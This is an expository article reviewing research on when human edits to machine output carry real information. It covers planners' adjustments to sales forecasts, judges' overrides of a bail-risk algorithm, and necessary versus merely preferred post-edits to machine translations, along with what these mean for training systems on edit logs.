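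If the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments, the average gain across all 7,405 adjusted forecasts would have been much larger, about 9 points instead of 3.6, and the planners would have had less work. Fildes and Goodwin calculate a gain of over 20 points from a ban, but that figure is an average over the lowered forecasts alone, so it can't be compared directly with the 3.6.

Average percentage errors also tend to make upward adjustments look worse, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. The median error is less sensitive to extreme cases, and at the manufacturers it fell even for raised forecasts. A few very large overestimates seem to have caused much of the increase in average error.

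Larger adjustments were more reliable. Fildes and colleagues divided the adjustments at the median size and checked how often each half went in the right direction:

| | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners need some courage to make a large change, so they make one only when they have a good reason. The small upward changes at the retailer improved accuracy less than half the time. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, reports that smaller adjustments often reduced accuracy, though each can do only a little harm.

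The researchers think optimism is a more likely cause of wrong-direction adjustments than mistiming, where planners are right about an event but wrong about when it will take effect. For instance, they might expect a promotion to raise sales a month before it does. If mistiming were the cause, the adjustment in the next period should usually have been in the right direction. But at the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction, about the same as the usual rate.

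### How much of this was new information

The regression weights show a different pattern from the accuracy figures. At the manufacturers, downward adjustments had a weight of 0.99, so they were almost exactly the right size on average. Upward adjustments had a weight of 0.45, so when a planner added 50 units, sales tended to be only about 22 units higher.

The retailer's upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, but their weight was 0.27, clearly different from zero. This makes sense because its planners were often choosing a stock level, which they presumably set higher when they expected to sell more.

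Some of these weights probably overstate what the planners knew, because the forecasting systems were crude. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than the system's forecasts, and even than the forecasts that planners had lowered (an average error of 24.5% against 28.5%). Planners there may often have lowered a forecast because they noticed that recent sales were weak, which a better system could have detected by itself.

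Fildes and colleagues also ran the regressions with the latest sales figure and the latest forecast error included. The weight on downward adjustments fell from 0.62 to 0.37 for the retailer, but only from 0.99 to 0.80 for the manufacturers. This comparison is slightly unfair to the planners, who had only a provisional version of the latest sales when they made their forecasts. The manufacturers' downward adjustments are the best evidence in the study that planners knew things the system could not have worked out from past sales. The forecasts with these adjustments had an average error of 26.6%, against 41.4% from repeating the previous month's sales.

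### Results from larger studies and better models

If planners add most when the software is poor, they should add less when it is good. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, studied forecasts for individual product lines (SKUs, or stock-keeping units) at a pharmaceutical company with headquarters in the Netherlands. Every month, the company's software refitted a range of statistical models and chose one that had recently performed well. About 50 experts in 35 countries then gave their own forecasts, which differed from the software's about 90% of the time. The study found that the experts' forecasts were equally good at best and more often worse, because the experts put too much weight on their own contribution.

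Not all of these differences were edits. *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) describes a survey in which 22 of 42 experts didn't use the model's forecast as an input to their own. A log that pairs the two forecasts would make it look as if these experts had corrected the model's.

An expert's contribution can be useful even when it is given too much weight. Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, found that a weighted mix of the model and expert forecasts was usually the most accurate, which suggests that the experts knew something useful. But in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit* (2013), they added the experts' past knowledge to the statistical models as extra variables and concluded that, on average, it did not correspond to anything the models systematically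 left out.

The two results can both be true if the experts mostly knew about one-off events. Advance knowledge of a new tax law improves the forecast for the month when it takes effect, but a model can't learn much from it about other months. If this is right, training on edits would be less useful, because the log would contain real information that the system could not reuse.

The more recent *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analyzed 30 million daily machine-learning forecasts for individual products and stores at a large European retailer. Planners made large upward adjustments more often than large downward ones, although the upward ones were often inaccurate and the downward ones were generally more accurate. On average, the planners did not improve accuracy. The difference between raising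 and lowering a forecast seems to have persisted despite better software.

The broadest analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), used the roughly 147,000 forecasts behind Fildes and Goodwin's finding that adjustments helped only about half of the products, and examined what planners were responding to. It found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They appeared to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting sales. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, again did better, though results varied between the datasets.

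This makes it unsafe to assume that planners who edit a lot are well informed, but their edits can still be informative. In the promotion example, the planner's edits are informative and still make the forecasts worse.

Planners may have more to add when they forecast further ahead. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) ran a field experiment in retail, reported in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*. They found that human changes to machine-learning forecasts helped most over long horizons with low uncertainty and least over short horizons with high uncertainty. The pharmaceutical data partly support this. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that the experts reduced accuracy at every horizon, but least at the distant ones.

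### Bail judges and missing outcomes

In forecasting, the sales figures arrive whether or not the planner changed the forecast, but in many other settings the person's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied such a case in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, where judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

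If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved. The records alone are very weak evidence of whether the overrides were right. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on how one assumes the detained defendants would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by using the court's system for assigning cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place went to whichever judge was on duty, so different judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and those defendants' behavior gives a good idea of how the whole group would behave. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants released, then extended the fitted line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated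 this for a range of risk scores to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had made the decisions.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases fewer people but agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest performs the same as the algorithm. A judge does better or worse only by ranking the defendants differently.

Across 37,855 cases and 62 judges, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random. The 69% is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, but a simpler comparison also favors random release. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

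The judges might have had a goal other than preventing misconduct, but the law in this city doesn't allow that, and the results hardly changed when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The estimates also depend on extending the fitted lines correctly. A more cautious method extends them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the most favourable case for the judges beyond that. By that method, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

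The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information the risk score used. The better judges outperformed the predictions of their decisions, so the part that the second algorithm couldn't reproduce seems to have contained real information. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, which suggests that whatever else they were using was mostly noise.

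Some of that noise came from judges' reactions to other cases. According to NBER's 2024 summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the weaker judges' release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The better judges' rate didn't drop. In a survey, the better judges also gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

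A system trained on all these overrides would learn mostly from judges whose changes made the decisions worse. Training only on the better judges would require identifying them. With only about 600 cases per judge in the court's records, Angelova and colleagues found the individual estimates too imprecise to tell reliably how well any particular judge performed. The differences between judges do seem to last, though. After allowing for statistical noise, performance in the first half of a judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half.

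## How much of an edit is the editor's habit or private aim

An edit is habitual when someone could predict it from the editor's past behaviour and it doesn't bring the output closer to the outcome. If a planner raises the umbrella forecast every autumn because the software ignores the seasons, the edit is predictable but not habitual, because it brings the forecast closer to actual sales.

Three kinds of behaviour can make a final forecast differ from the best estimate of sales, and people often confuse them:

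- **Stable bias.** The planner is optimistic and adds about 10 units to every forecast, but sales don't rise to match.
- **Random inconsistency.** The planner adds 2 units to a forecast on Monday and 18 to an identical one on Thursday.
- **A different target.** The planner is working out how much stock to order and adds 10 units as a reserve.

An optimist and a cautious stock planner can leave identical edit logs. An editor's inconsistency also adds no information about sales, though it isn't strictly a habit because nobody can predict it.

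Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, describe how an expert's final forecast *y′* depends on the draft *y* with a simple equation:

$$y' = a + b\,y + r$$

The constant *a* is an amount the expert always adds, and *b* measures how closely the expert follows the draft. The remainder *r*, labeled "intuition" in the paper, averages zero. An expert with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 follows the draft on average, and one with *b* = 0 ignores it.

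The equation separates what is constant from what varies, but it doesn't show what causes either. A positive *a* may come from optimism or from a belief that forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high. *r* may reflect advance knowledge of a promotion or only the expert's mood.

### Adjustments that repeat themselves

The best-known evidence of habit comes from the pharmaceutical company described in the previous section. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) studied experts in 37 countries and found their adjustments largely predictable. The expert's own earlier adjustment had about three times the weight of the model's past errors in predicting a new adjustment. One would expect those errors to matter more if the experts had mainly been responding to them. Franses and Legerstee's 2007 working paper, *Dynamics of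 expert adjustment to model-based forecast*, reports that even the direction of an adjustment was partly predictable.

It is harder to say how predictable the adjustments were. In another paper on the same company, *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* (2007), Franses and Legerstee found that past adjustments and past errors explained, on average, 51% of the variation in current adjustments for forecasts one month ahead and 62% for forecasts six months ahead.

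Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Each regression covered a single product, with at most 19 usable months of data and at least nine explanatory variables. Nine columns of random numbers would explain about half of the variation in 19 data points by chance. The weights on past adjustments are better evidence, because they added up to about 0.5, while chance alone would give weights that averaged around zero. A sum of 0.5 means that if the adjustments in the earlier months had all been 100 units higher, the next one would tend to be about 50 units higher.

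Some of this persistence may come from double counting, where the expert corrects for something the model has already taken into account. Suppose a product usually sells 100 units a month and then sells 140. The model raises its next forecast to 110. The expert sees the same jump and adds another 10, so one month's sales raise the forecast twice. In *Experts' Stated Behavior*, a survey of 42 of the company's forecasters, respondents felt they needed to adjust more when past sales had fluctuated a lot. According to Legerstee and colleagues, managers in the survey also said they used recent sales figures when adjusting, although they knew the model already included them.

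The other likely cause is that about half of the surveyed experts didn't use the model's forecast at all. Franses and Legerstee point out in their 2011 paper on forecast quality that if an expert and a model forecast in different ways, they will tend to disagree in the same direction month after month. A system trained on the log would copy that pattern, even though it would reflect how the expert forecasts rather than how they edit.

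The managers kept the habit even though part of their bonuses depended on how successful their forecasts were. Personal characteristics seem to have mattered too, though a manager's age presumably doesn't affect a medicine's sales. Legerstee and Franses (2007), in *Competence and confidence effects in experts' forecast adjustments*, found that younger and older managers adjusted more than middle-aged ones, and that women adjusted less than men, except when they had more experience.

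An expert's adjustments can also reflect both habit and knowledge. Franses and Legerstee divided the data into 171 combinations of country and product category. The experts' contributions had a significant positive weight in predicting sales one month ahead in 85 of them, and a significant negative weight in only 12. Experts whose adjustments were more predictable were less likely to add something useful, though small samples may partly explain this, because with fewer months of data, adjustments look more predictable and a real contribution is harder to detect.

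### Editing to look busy, and editing to fit a story

Planners make "calling card" changes to forecasts to show that they are working, and these are probably the purest habitual edits. One of the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. People who have spent an afternoon in a meeting may feel they ought to change something.

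This would also help explain the consultant's anecdote about early items getting more changes, since people feel after a while that they have done enough to justify the meeting. If the anecdote is right, a product's place on the agenda helps predict whether people will change its forecast, even though the agenda has nothing to do with demand. Anyone with a log of the item order could check this.

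A less obvious source of edits is people's ability to explain almost anything. In one example from Fildes and Goodwin, the explanation for a rise in sales was that customers were stocking up before a price increase. They hadn't stocked up before the previous year's increase, supposedly because interest rates were high and the future was uncertain. Both explanations may be true, but a planner who can explain every movement in a graph will also find reasons to edit after random ones, which adds random changes to the log.

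*Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, by Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, reports two experiments on a similar problem. Forecasters received a statistical forecast, the average increase in sales from past promotions, and other information whose predictive value was low or unknown. Suppose past promotions raised sales by 50% on average, and the planner hears that a celebrity will appear in the next one. Without data on celebrities, the safest estimate is still 50%, particularly as some past promotions may also have used them. The forecasters in the experiments misinterpreted the extra information, and it distracted them from the average. Two planners who hear different stories about the same promotion may therefore make different edits, even if neither story helps to predict sales.

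### The retailer that was forecasting something else

The retailer's planners often entered a stock level as their forecast, which helps to explain why their upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin also report that 83% of these adjustments were too large or in the wrong direction.

An upward adjustment that is too large, or that should have been downward, leaves the final number above actual sales. This is an error in a forecast, but a stock level is meant to exceed sales. If all the raised numbers had been stock levels, they would have covered demand about 83% of the time.

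That doesn't make them good stock levels. The planners had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their adjustments left the shops with too much stock or too little. Suppose a product's sales are normally distributed, with an expected value of 500 units and a standard deviation of 40. A stock of 550 will be enough about 89% of the time. If sales vary twice as much, it will be enough only about 73% of the time. A planner who adds 10% to everything is therefore taking very different risks with different products.

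Fildes and Goodwin recommend that the planner first estimate the most likely sales and then separately decide how much extra stock to hold. This would also produce a much better log, because a developer could train a forecasting system on the first number and a stock-control system on the second without having to infer what the planner meant.

Asking for an honest forecast may not be enough, though. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports an experiment with 368 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Each received 30 weeks of sales figures and forecast demand for the next week. The researchers told them to give only the most likely demand, explained that other departments would deal with stock, and paid them for accuracy.

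Some participants also learned the retailer's service level, which is the target probability of not running out of stock. This was irrelevant to the task, but the participants who saw a high target forecast too much. The table shows the average bias for a product with a long shelf life:

| Service level shown | Ordinary weeks | Promotion weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.2% |
| 98.5% | +3.4% | +7.2% |
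| 85% | −3.9% | −2.9% |

The 85% row suggests that people reacted to whether the target sounded high or low, rather than simply working out a stock level. Stock that covers demand 85% of the time has to be well above the most likely demand, so stock planners would have raised their forecasts here too. But the participants who saw the 85% target, which is low for this industry, didn't forecast too much. The researchers suggest that people may have expected a retailer with a low target to run less successful promotions.

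These participants made forecasts from scratch rather than editing a draft, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real edit log. The experiment still makes the line between a private aim and a bias less clear, because someone who spends years around stock targets may let them influence a forecast even when trying to leave them out.

### Reactions to a system labelled AI

Edits also depend on what people expect from the system. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one.

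People reasonably made larger adjustments when a system performed badly and smaller ones as it improved. But in both the laboratory and the field, they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI. The researchers attribute this to people expecting more from AI and being more disappointed when it makes mistakes.

The label had less effect by itself. In the laboratory, McKinley and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and traditional forecasts apart from the reaction to performance, but planners in the field made larger adjustments to the AI forecasts overall. The laboratory result is better evidence about the label, because the retailer changed the system as well as its name, and planners may have been wary of something new.

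If two systems perform equally badly and people correct one of them more, the difference comes from the people, though the stronger reaction isn't necessarily a mistake. A log from the first months after a launch may contain many edits that reflect this disappointment. A developer who trains on it should at least know what the planners had been told about the system and how well it had been performing when they made each edit.

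### What a model of the editor is worth

If so much of an editor's behaviour is predictable, a developer could replace the editor with a model of that behaviour. Psychologists and management researchers found decades ago that replacing people with models of their own decisions can work surprisingly well. Edward Bowman argued in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963) that experienced managers respond sensibly on average but erratically from one occasion to the next, so a formula fitted to their past decisions could do better than they did.

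Lewis Goldberg tested the idea on clinical psychologists in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). The psychologists used scores from a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Simple formulas that imitated their judgments tended to be slightly more accurate than the psychologists. Robyn Dawes found something similar for a university admissions committee in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971).

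The formulas work because they give the same answer every time they receive the same inputs. A short calculation shows what else they keep and lose. Suppose the draft is right on average, and the planner's adjustment has three parts:

$$y'-y = a + u + n$$

Here *a* is a constant bias, *u* is a correction based on private knowledge, and *n* is random inconsistency. Assume that *u* and *n* average zero, are unrelated to each other and can't be predicted from the system's inputs. Assume also that the planner uses the private knowledge correctly. If *D* is the draft's average squared error, then

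$$\text{planner's error} = D - \operatorname{Var}(u) + a^2 + \operatorname{Var}(n)$$

$$\text{error of the planner's model} = D + a^2$$

The model of the planner always adds *a* to the draft, so it removes the planner's inconsistency but keeps all of the bias and loses the private knowledge. It beats the planner only if the inconsistency does more harm than the private knowledge does good.

For example, let the planner's bias be 10 units, the inconsistency have a standard deviation of 20 units, and the draft have an average squared error of 900. In the second row of the table, private knowledge could remove 600 of that 900:

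| Average squared error | Planner | Model of the planner | Untouched draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner knows nothing extra | 1,400 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Planner has private knowledge | 800 | 1,000 | 900 |

In the first row, the model does much better than the planner, as the old studies would suggest, but the company would do better still by leaving the draft unedited. In the second row, replacing the planner with the model makes the forecasts worse.

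The older studies avoided both problems. Goldberg's psychologists worked only from the test scores, so they had no private knowledge that the formula could miss. Goldberg also mainly compared the formula with the judge, whereas a model of an editor also has to beat the draft the editor started from. Bowman's argument depended on managers being about right on average, which poorly describes planners who usually raise forecasts too far.

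Imitation training on forecasts produces this kind of model when it minimizes squared error, because the model then learns the planner's average number, as in the earlier promotion example. Imitation training on text may not remove the inconsistency. A language model learns how likely each version is, so if its editors sometimes write "40%" and sometimes "forty per cent", a system that samples from those probabilities will also switch between them.

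To correct the bias, the company needs to compare the planner's forecasts with actual sales. It can then see that the forecasts are 10 units too high on average and subtract 10 from each, which would reduce the planner's average squared error by 100 in either row of the table.

### Adding past edits to the forecasting model

*Expert opinion versus expertise in forecasting* (Franses, McAleer and Legerstee, 2009) built models of three of the pharmaceutical company's experts, in the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden. Each model predicted an expert's forecast from the company's own forecast, sales two months earlier, past errors and the expert's previous adjustment. These inputs were all already in the company's records, so the models couldn't contain any private knowledge.

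The models of the experts still helped to predict sales, and they carried more weight than the company's statistical forecasts. In one case, the company's forecast added nothing significant once the expert's model was included. The test was small and favourable, because it covered only three experts, all of whom had a lower median error than the company's software, and the researchers used the same months to build and check the models.

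The same expert shows that predictable behaviour isn't always bad. Rearranging the estimates shows that if this expert's forecast from two months earlier had been 100 units higher, the current forecast would tend to be 59 units higher, whereas if actual sales in that month had been 100 units higher, it would rise by only 13 units. Giving more weight to an earlier forecast than to actual sales can be sensible when monthly sales vary randomly. The expert's median squared error was about a seventh of the software's.

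In a broader test, Franses and Legerstee (2013) found that adding experts' past judgments to statistical models didn't improve accuracy on average. This held across various models, sample periods and accuracy measures, but adding the judgments could help when the statistical model performed poorly.

This fits the results for the three experts. When the software handles past sales badly, an expert's regular corrections contain a better way of handling them, which a model can learn. But a better statistical model trained on actual sales might learn the same thing without the experts. When the software is already good, adding the predictable part of the edits fixes little and mostly introduces the experts' habits.

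## Necessary and preferred corrections in machine translation

Someone who knows both languages has to judge whether a draft translation needed an edit, because no later result shows whether the edit helped, as sales figures eventually do for a planner's edit. An edit is a necessary correction if the draft would be wrong in fact, meaning, grammar or function without it, and a preferred correction if the draft was already acceptable and the editor liked another version better.

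De Almeida (2013), in *Translating the post-editor*, applied a similar test to translations of software manuals, and her instructions to editors include an example of each kind of correction. In the first, the English source has users who "will still be prompted to confirm" an upgrade, but the Portuguese draft has "não será solicitado" (will not be prompted), so deleting "não" is necessary. In the second, an editor changes "o protocolo exato" (the exact protocol) to "o protocolo específico" (the specific protocol). This change is only preferred, because the draft was already correct.

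Real edits often mix the two. Góis, Cho and Martins (2020), in *Learning Non-Monotonic Automatic Post-Editing of Translations from Human Orderings*, print a German example from the manual of a graphics program. The English sentence explains that lowering the opacity makes the underlying artwork visible through the surface of an object, stroke, fill or text. The test divides the editor's changes like this:

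| Change to the German draft | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Adds "der", "der" and "des", and changes "Text" to "Textes" | Supplies the articles and the ending that the grammar requires | Necessary |
| "oder" becomes "bzw." | Replaces "or" with a near-synonym common in technical German | Preferred |
| "zugrunde liegende" becomes "darunterliegende" | Replaces one word for "underlying" with another | Borderline |
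| "angezeigt" becomes "sichtbar" | Replaces "displayed" with "visible" | Borderline |

The two German words for "underlying" are a borderline case. "Zugrunde liegend" usually describes the basis of something, such as an underlying assumption, while "darunterliegend" describes something physically beneath. A strict judge could call the draft a mistranslation, though a lenient one could reply that nobody using the program would misunderstand it.

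Whether other borderline edits count as necessary depends on the instructions. Finnish has separate singular and plural forms of "you", and a draft studied in *Post-editing quality* (Koponen and Salmi, 2017) mixed them. Koponen and Salmi counted changes that made the forms consistent as unnecessary because they had asked for a light edit, which should correct meaning and grammar but leave style alone. They note that consistency would matter more in a full edit.

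### Why HTER counts both kinds alike

HTER, the edit rate introduced earlier, uses the smallest number of edits that turns the draft into the final version:

$$\text{HTER}=\frac{\text{insertions}+\text{deletions}+\text{substitutions}+\text{moved phrases}}{\text{number of words in } y'}$$

The editor's version of the German sentence differs from the draft by eight edits and has 22 words, ignoring punctuation, so the draft's HTER is 36%. With only the four necessary edits, the sentence would have had 23 words and the HTER would have been 17%. HTER counts necessary and preferred edits equally, so the editor's taste can easily double the score.

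Like other measures of editing effort, it does not measure how serious an error is. The harmless change from "exato" to "específico" scores 14% (one edit in seven words), while deleting "não" scores only 4% (one in 28).

HTER is also a poor measure of effort, because it leaves out everything that happened between the draft and the final version. Góis and colleagues had keystroke records for about 16,000 English–German segments. People inserted or deleted 14.5 words on average per edited segment, although 6.6 insertions or deletions would have produced the same result. Much of the difference came from hesitation, such as typing a word and then removing it. A model that Góis and colleagues trained to reproduce all of these steps did significantly worse than models trained on the shortest sequence of edits.

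### How many edits the draft needed

Koponen and Salmi asked translation students to edit a Finnish machine translation of a BBC web page and analyzed the work of five of them. The instructions were to use as much of the draft as possible and to change sentence structure only where the meaning was wrong or unclear. The two researchers then judged each of the 679 edits twice, once for whether the draft needed it and once for whether the result was correct:

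| | Draft needed the edit | Draft didn't need it | Partly needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result correct | 377 | 235 | 8 |
| Result wrong | 20 | 36 | 3 |

About 35% of the edits (235) were correct but unnecessary, which the paper's summary rounds down to 34%. Adding the 36 unnecessary edits that introduced an error brings the share of edits that changed something already right to 40%.

About 84% of insertions were necessary to correct a real error, compared with 20% of changes to word order and 30% of deletions. Finnish word order is fairly free, and most of the deleted words were pronouns that Finnish speakers can leave out. A developer could use these differences to give some types of edit less weight in training, but would have to measure them again for each language.

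*A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019) covered 33 students, including the original five. Each student edited the same page, parts of which had been translated by three systems: a neural network, an older statistical system and one built on hand-written grammar rules.

| | Neural | Statistical | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 1,667 | 1,499 | 1,972 |
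| Edits as a share of all words | 42.6% | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| Edits that were correct but unnecessary | 35% | 26% | 61% |
| Number of edits the draft needed | 1,044 | 1,069 | 708 |

The rule-based system's drafts needed clearly fewer corrections than those of the other two systems, but students edited them slightly more. A developer who compared the systems by the total amount of editing would have rejected the one with the fewest errors. The rule-based system consistently used the plural "you" and wrote out pronouns that Finnish usually omits, and the students kept changing both, though neither change was necessary.

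The students may still have had good reason for these changes. Koponen and colleagues suggest that when nearly everyone makes the same unnecessary change, they are probably trying to make the text easier to read. Finnish with all of its pronouns written out is correct but stilted, so an edit that the grammar doesn't require can still be an improvement that most readers would notice.

De Almeida's editors worked on about 1,000 words of software documentation, ten of them into Brazilian Portuguese and eight into French. Most were professional translators, and she told them to avoid purely stylistic changes. She recorded the changes they made, the necessary ones they missed and the errors they introduced:

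| Share of everything recorded | French | Brazilian Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary changes made | 60% | 64% |
| Preferred changes made | 25% | 16% |
| Necessary changes missed | 11% | 15% |
| New errors introduced | 4% | 5% |

These percentages are easy to misread because the total includes needed changes that the editors missed. Of the 3,463 necessary and preferred changes the editors made, 23% were preferred. They missed 18% of the 3,220 changes that the drafts needed. A log of their edits would therefore contain many changes that corrected no error, and its final translations would still contain many real errors.

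De Almeida classified almost all the changes herself, and two other professionals checked about 5% of the segments. The exact figures depend on her judgment, but the differences between editors are too large to come from that alone. The five fastest Portuguese editors made from 9 to 58 preferred changes each, and the five fastest French editors made from 26 to 95.

### How far editors and judges disagree

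In the study of 33 students, pairs of researchers agreed 95% of the time on whether an edit was correct and 90% of the time on whether it was necessary. Chance would have produced agreement on necessity about half the time, so 90% is a good result. But the researchers had first listed acceptable solutions and settled some general questions, such as how to handle "you". Judges who hadn't agreed on these conventions would probably disagree more often.

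Editors differ a great deal in how much they change the same draft. In Koponen and Salmi's study, five students editing the same text had HTER scores from 26% to 50%. The student with the lowest score had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, but also accounted for more than half of the necessary corrections that the group missed. A low score can mean that an editor avoided unnecessary changes or overlooked errors.

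Koponen (2013), in *This translation is not too bad*, gave 11 Finnish speakers three machine translations of each of 139 short sentences. Each speaker picked the best translation and edited it if they thought it needed editing. For 78 of the sentences, all 11 picked the same translation. Everyone accepted it unchanged in 44 of these cases, and everyone edited it in one. In the other 33, some people accepted the translation and others changed it, so whether a log records any change to a draft can depend on who received it.

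Editors sometimes had strong preferences for particular words. For a question about whether somebody's daughter wanted to go to the most popular museum, eight people picked a translation that was essentially right, and six of them left it unchanged. The other three picked a translation with several errors and corrected it. The faulty version used a different Finnish verb for "want", and Koponen concludes that some editors would rather fix a bad draft containing their preferred expression than accept a good one without it. The three editors' corrections were necessary only because they had picked the faulty draft.

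Editors can agree that a draft is wrong but correct it differently. The BBC page promised to publish readers' names "unless you ask us not to", but the Finnish draft meant "unless you ask us to be". All five students in the smaller study changed it, each in a different way. One wrote "unless you forbid it", another wrote "unless you ask us not to publish", and one version was ungrammatical. The correction was necessary but its wording was a matter of taste, and a system that imitates one of these students learns the student's wording along with the correction.

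Professionals also change more than they need to. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) asked 17 professional reviewers to check Czech translations and fix only true errors, not matters of preference. Most of the texts had already been edited once, but the researchers mixed in an unedited machine translation and an existing human translation without labelling them. On a scale of similarity before and after review, where 1 means identical, the human translation scored 0.87 and the machine translation 0.92, so the reviewers changed the human translation more.

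The reviewers did this even though they recorded more serious errors in the machine translation, with an average severity of 0.83 per sentence against 0.59 in the human translation. This suggests that many of their changes to the human translation did not correct errors. But each version of a document seems to have gone to only one reviewer, so differences between reviewers may explain part of the result.

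The same study also shows how much the task matters. In the first round, a different group of professionals edited the same machine translation system's output to the industry's usual standard. The similarity between the raw and edited text was 0.80, compared with 0.92 when reviewers received the raw output and were told to fix only true errors. In a log that combined the two rounds, the same system would look much worse in the first round than in the second.

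### What translation systems learn from post-edits

Developers have used post-edits as training data since before large language models. Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, updated a neural translation system as corrections came in, and it did better than a system that stayed fixed. This is attractive because translators don't want to keep correcting the same term. But the system learns from the whole corrected sentence, so it can pick up the translator's favourite phrases along with the subject's vocabulary.

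Training a model to imitate edited translations can also make the original drafts more likely, even though the model never sees them in training. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a language model trained on 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian post-edits. The two versions share most of their words, so raising the probability of one tends to raise that of the other. The edited versions became more likely, as intended, but in Russian the drafts gained more.

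Berger and colleagues then tried preference learning on the same data. To compare the methods, they checked how often the model gave the edited version the higher probability on sentences it hadn't trained on:

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Imitation | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Preference learning | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Imitation, then both objectives together | 69.3% | 68.4% |

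In German, preference learning widened the gap without making the drafts more likely. In some of the Russian runs, both versions still became more likely. The untrained model had often translated the instructions, rather than the text, into Russian, so training made almost any reasonable translation more likely. The last method in the table also produced some of the best translations by automatic quality measures, but no people judged them.

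Berger and colleagues argue that the original drafts must have been erroneous because they needed correction. The Finnish studies suggest that this is wrong for a large share of edits. If a translator changes "exato" to "específico", preference learning trains the model to avoid a perfectly good word. Imitation makes a weaker mistake here, since it promotes the translator's choice without directly penalizing the alternative. Penalizing the replaced wording makes preference learning better at removing real errors but worse at ignoring taste.

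#### Correcting drafts automatically

Post-edits are also used to train a second system to correct the first one's drafts, a task called automatic post-editing. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, began running a competition for such systems in 2015. Teams received source texts, drafts and human corrections, and had to beat a baseline that left every draft unchanged. The main score was the edit distance between the system's version and the human's, so lower was better.

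Systems that correct machine-translated drafts could help a lot when the drafts came from older statistical translation. For the 2018 English–German test set, Góis and colleagues list a score of 24.2 for the unchanged drafts and 18.9 for the best system in their comparison, where lower is better. Neural translation left less to correct. In the 2019 English–Russian task, none of the submitted systems beat the unchanged drafts, which had also happened in the first competition in 2015.

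The 2019 data help to explain why. Berger and colleagues found that people had left 57% of the drafts in their Russian training set unedited. Any change a system makes to a draft that the human editor accepted lowers its score. A system that makes ten useful corrections and eleven needless ones of the same size therefore scores worse than one that changes nothing. Automatic post-editors are prone to over-correcting in this way, and their training data contain many needless corrections made by people.

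A system that scores worse than the unchanged drafts may not have made the translations worse, because the score compares its output with one person's corrections. If that person wrote "unless you forbid it" and the system wrote "unless you ask us not to publish", the score would penalize the system for a correct repair. It would also reward the system for guessing a needless change that the person happened to make.

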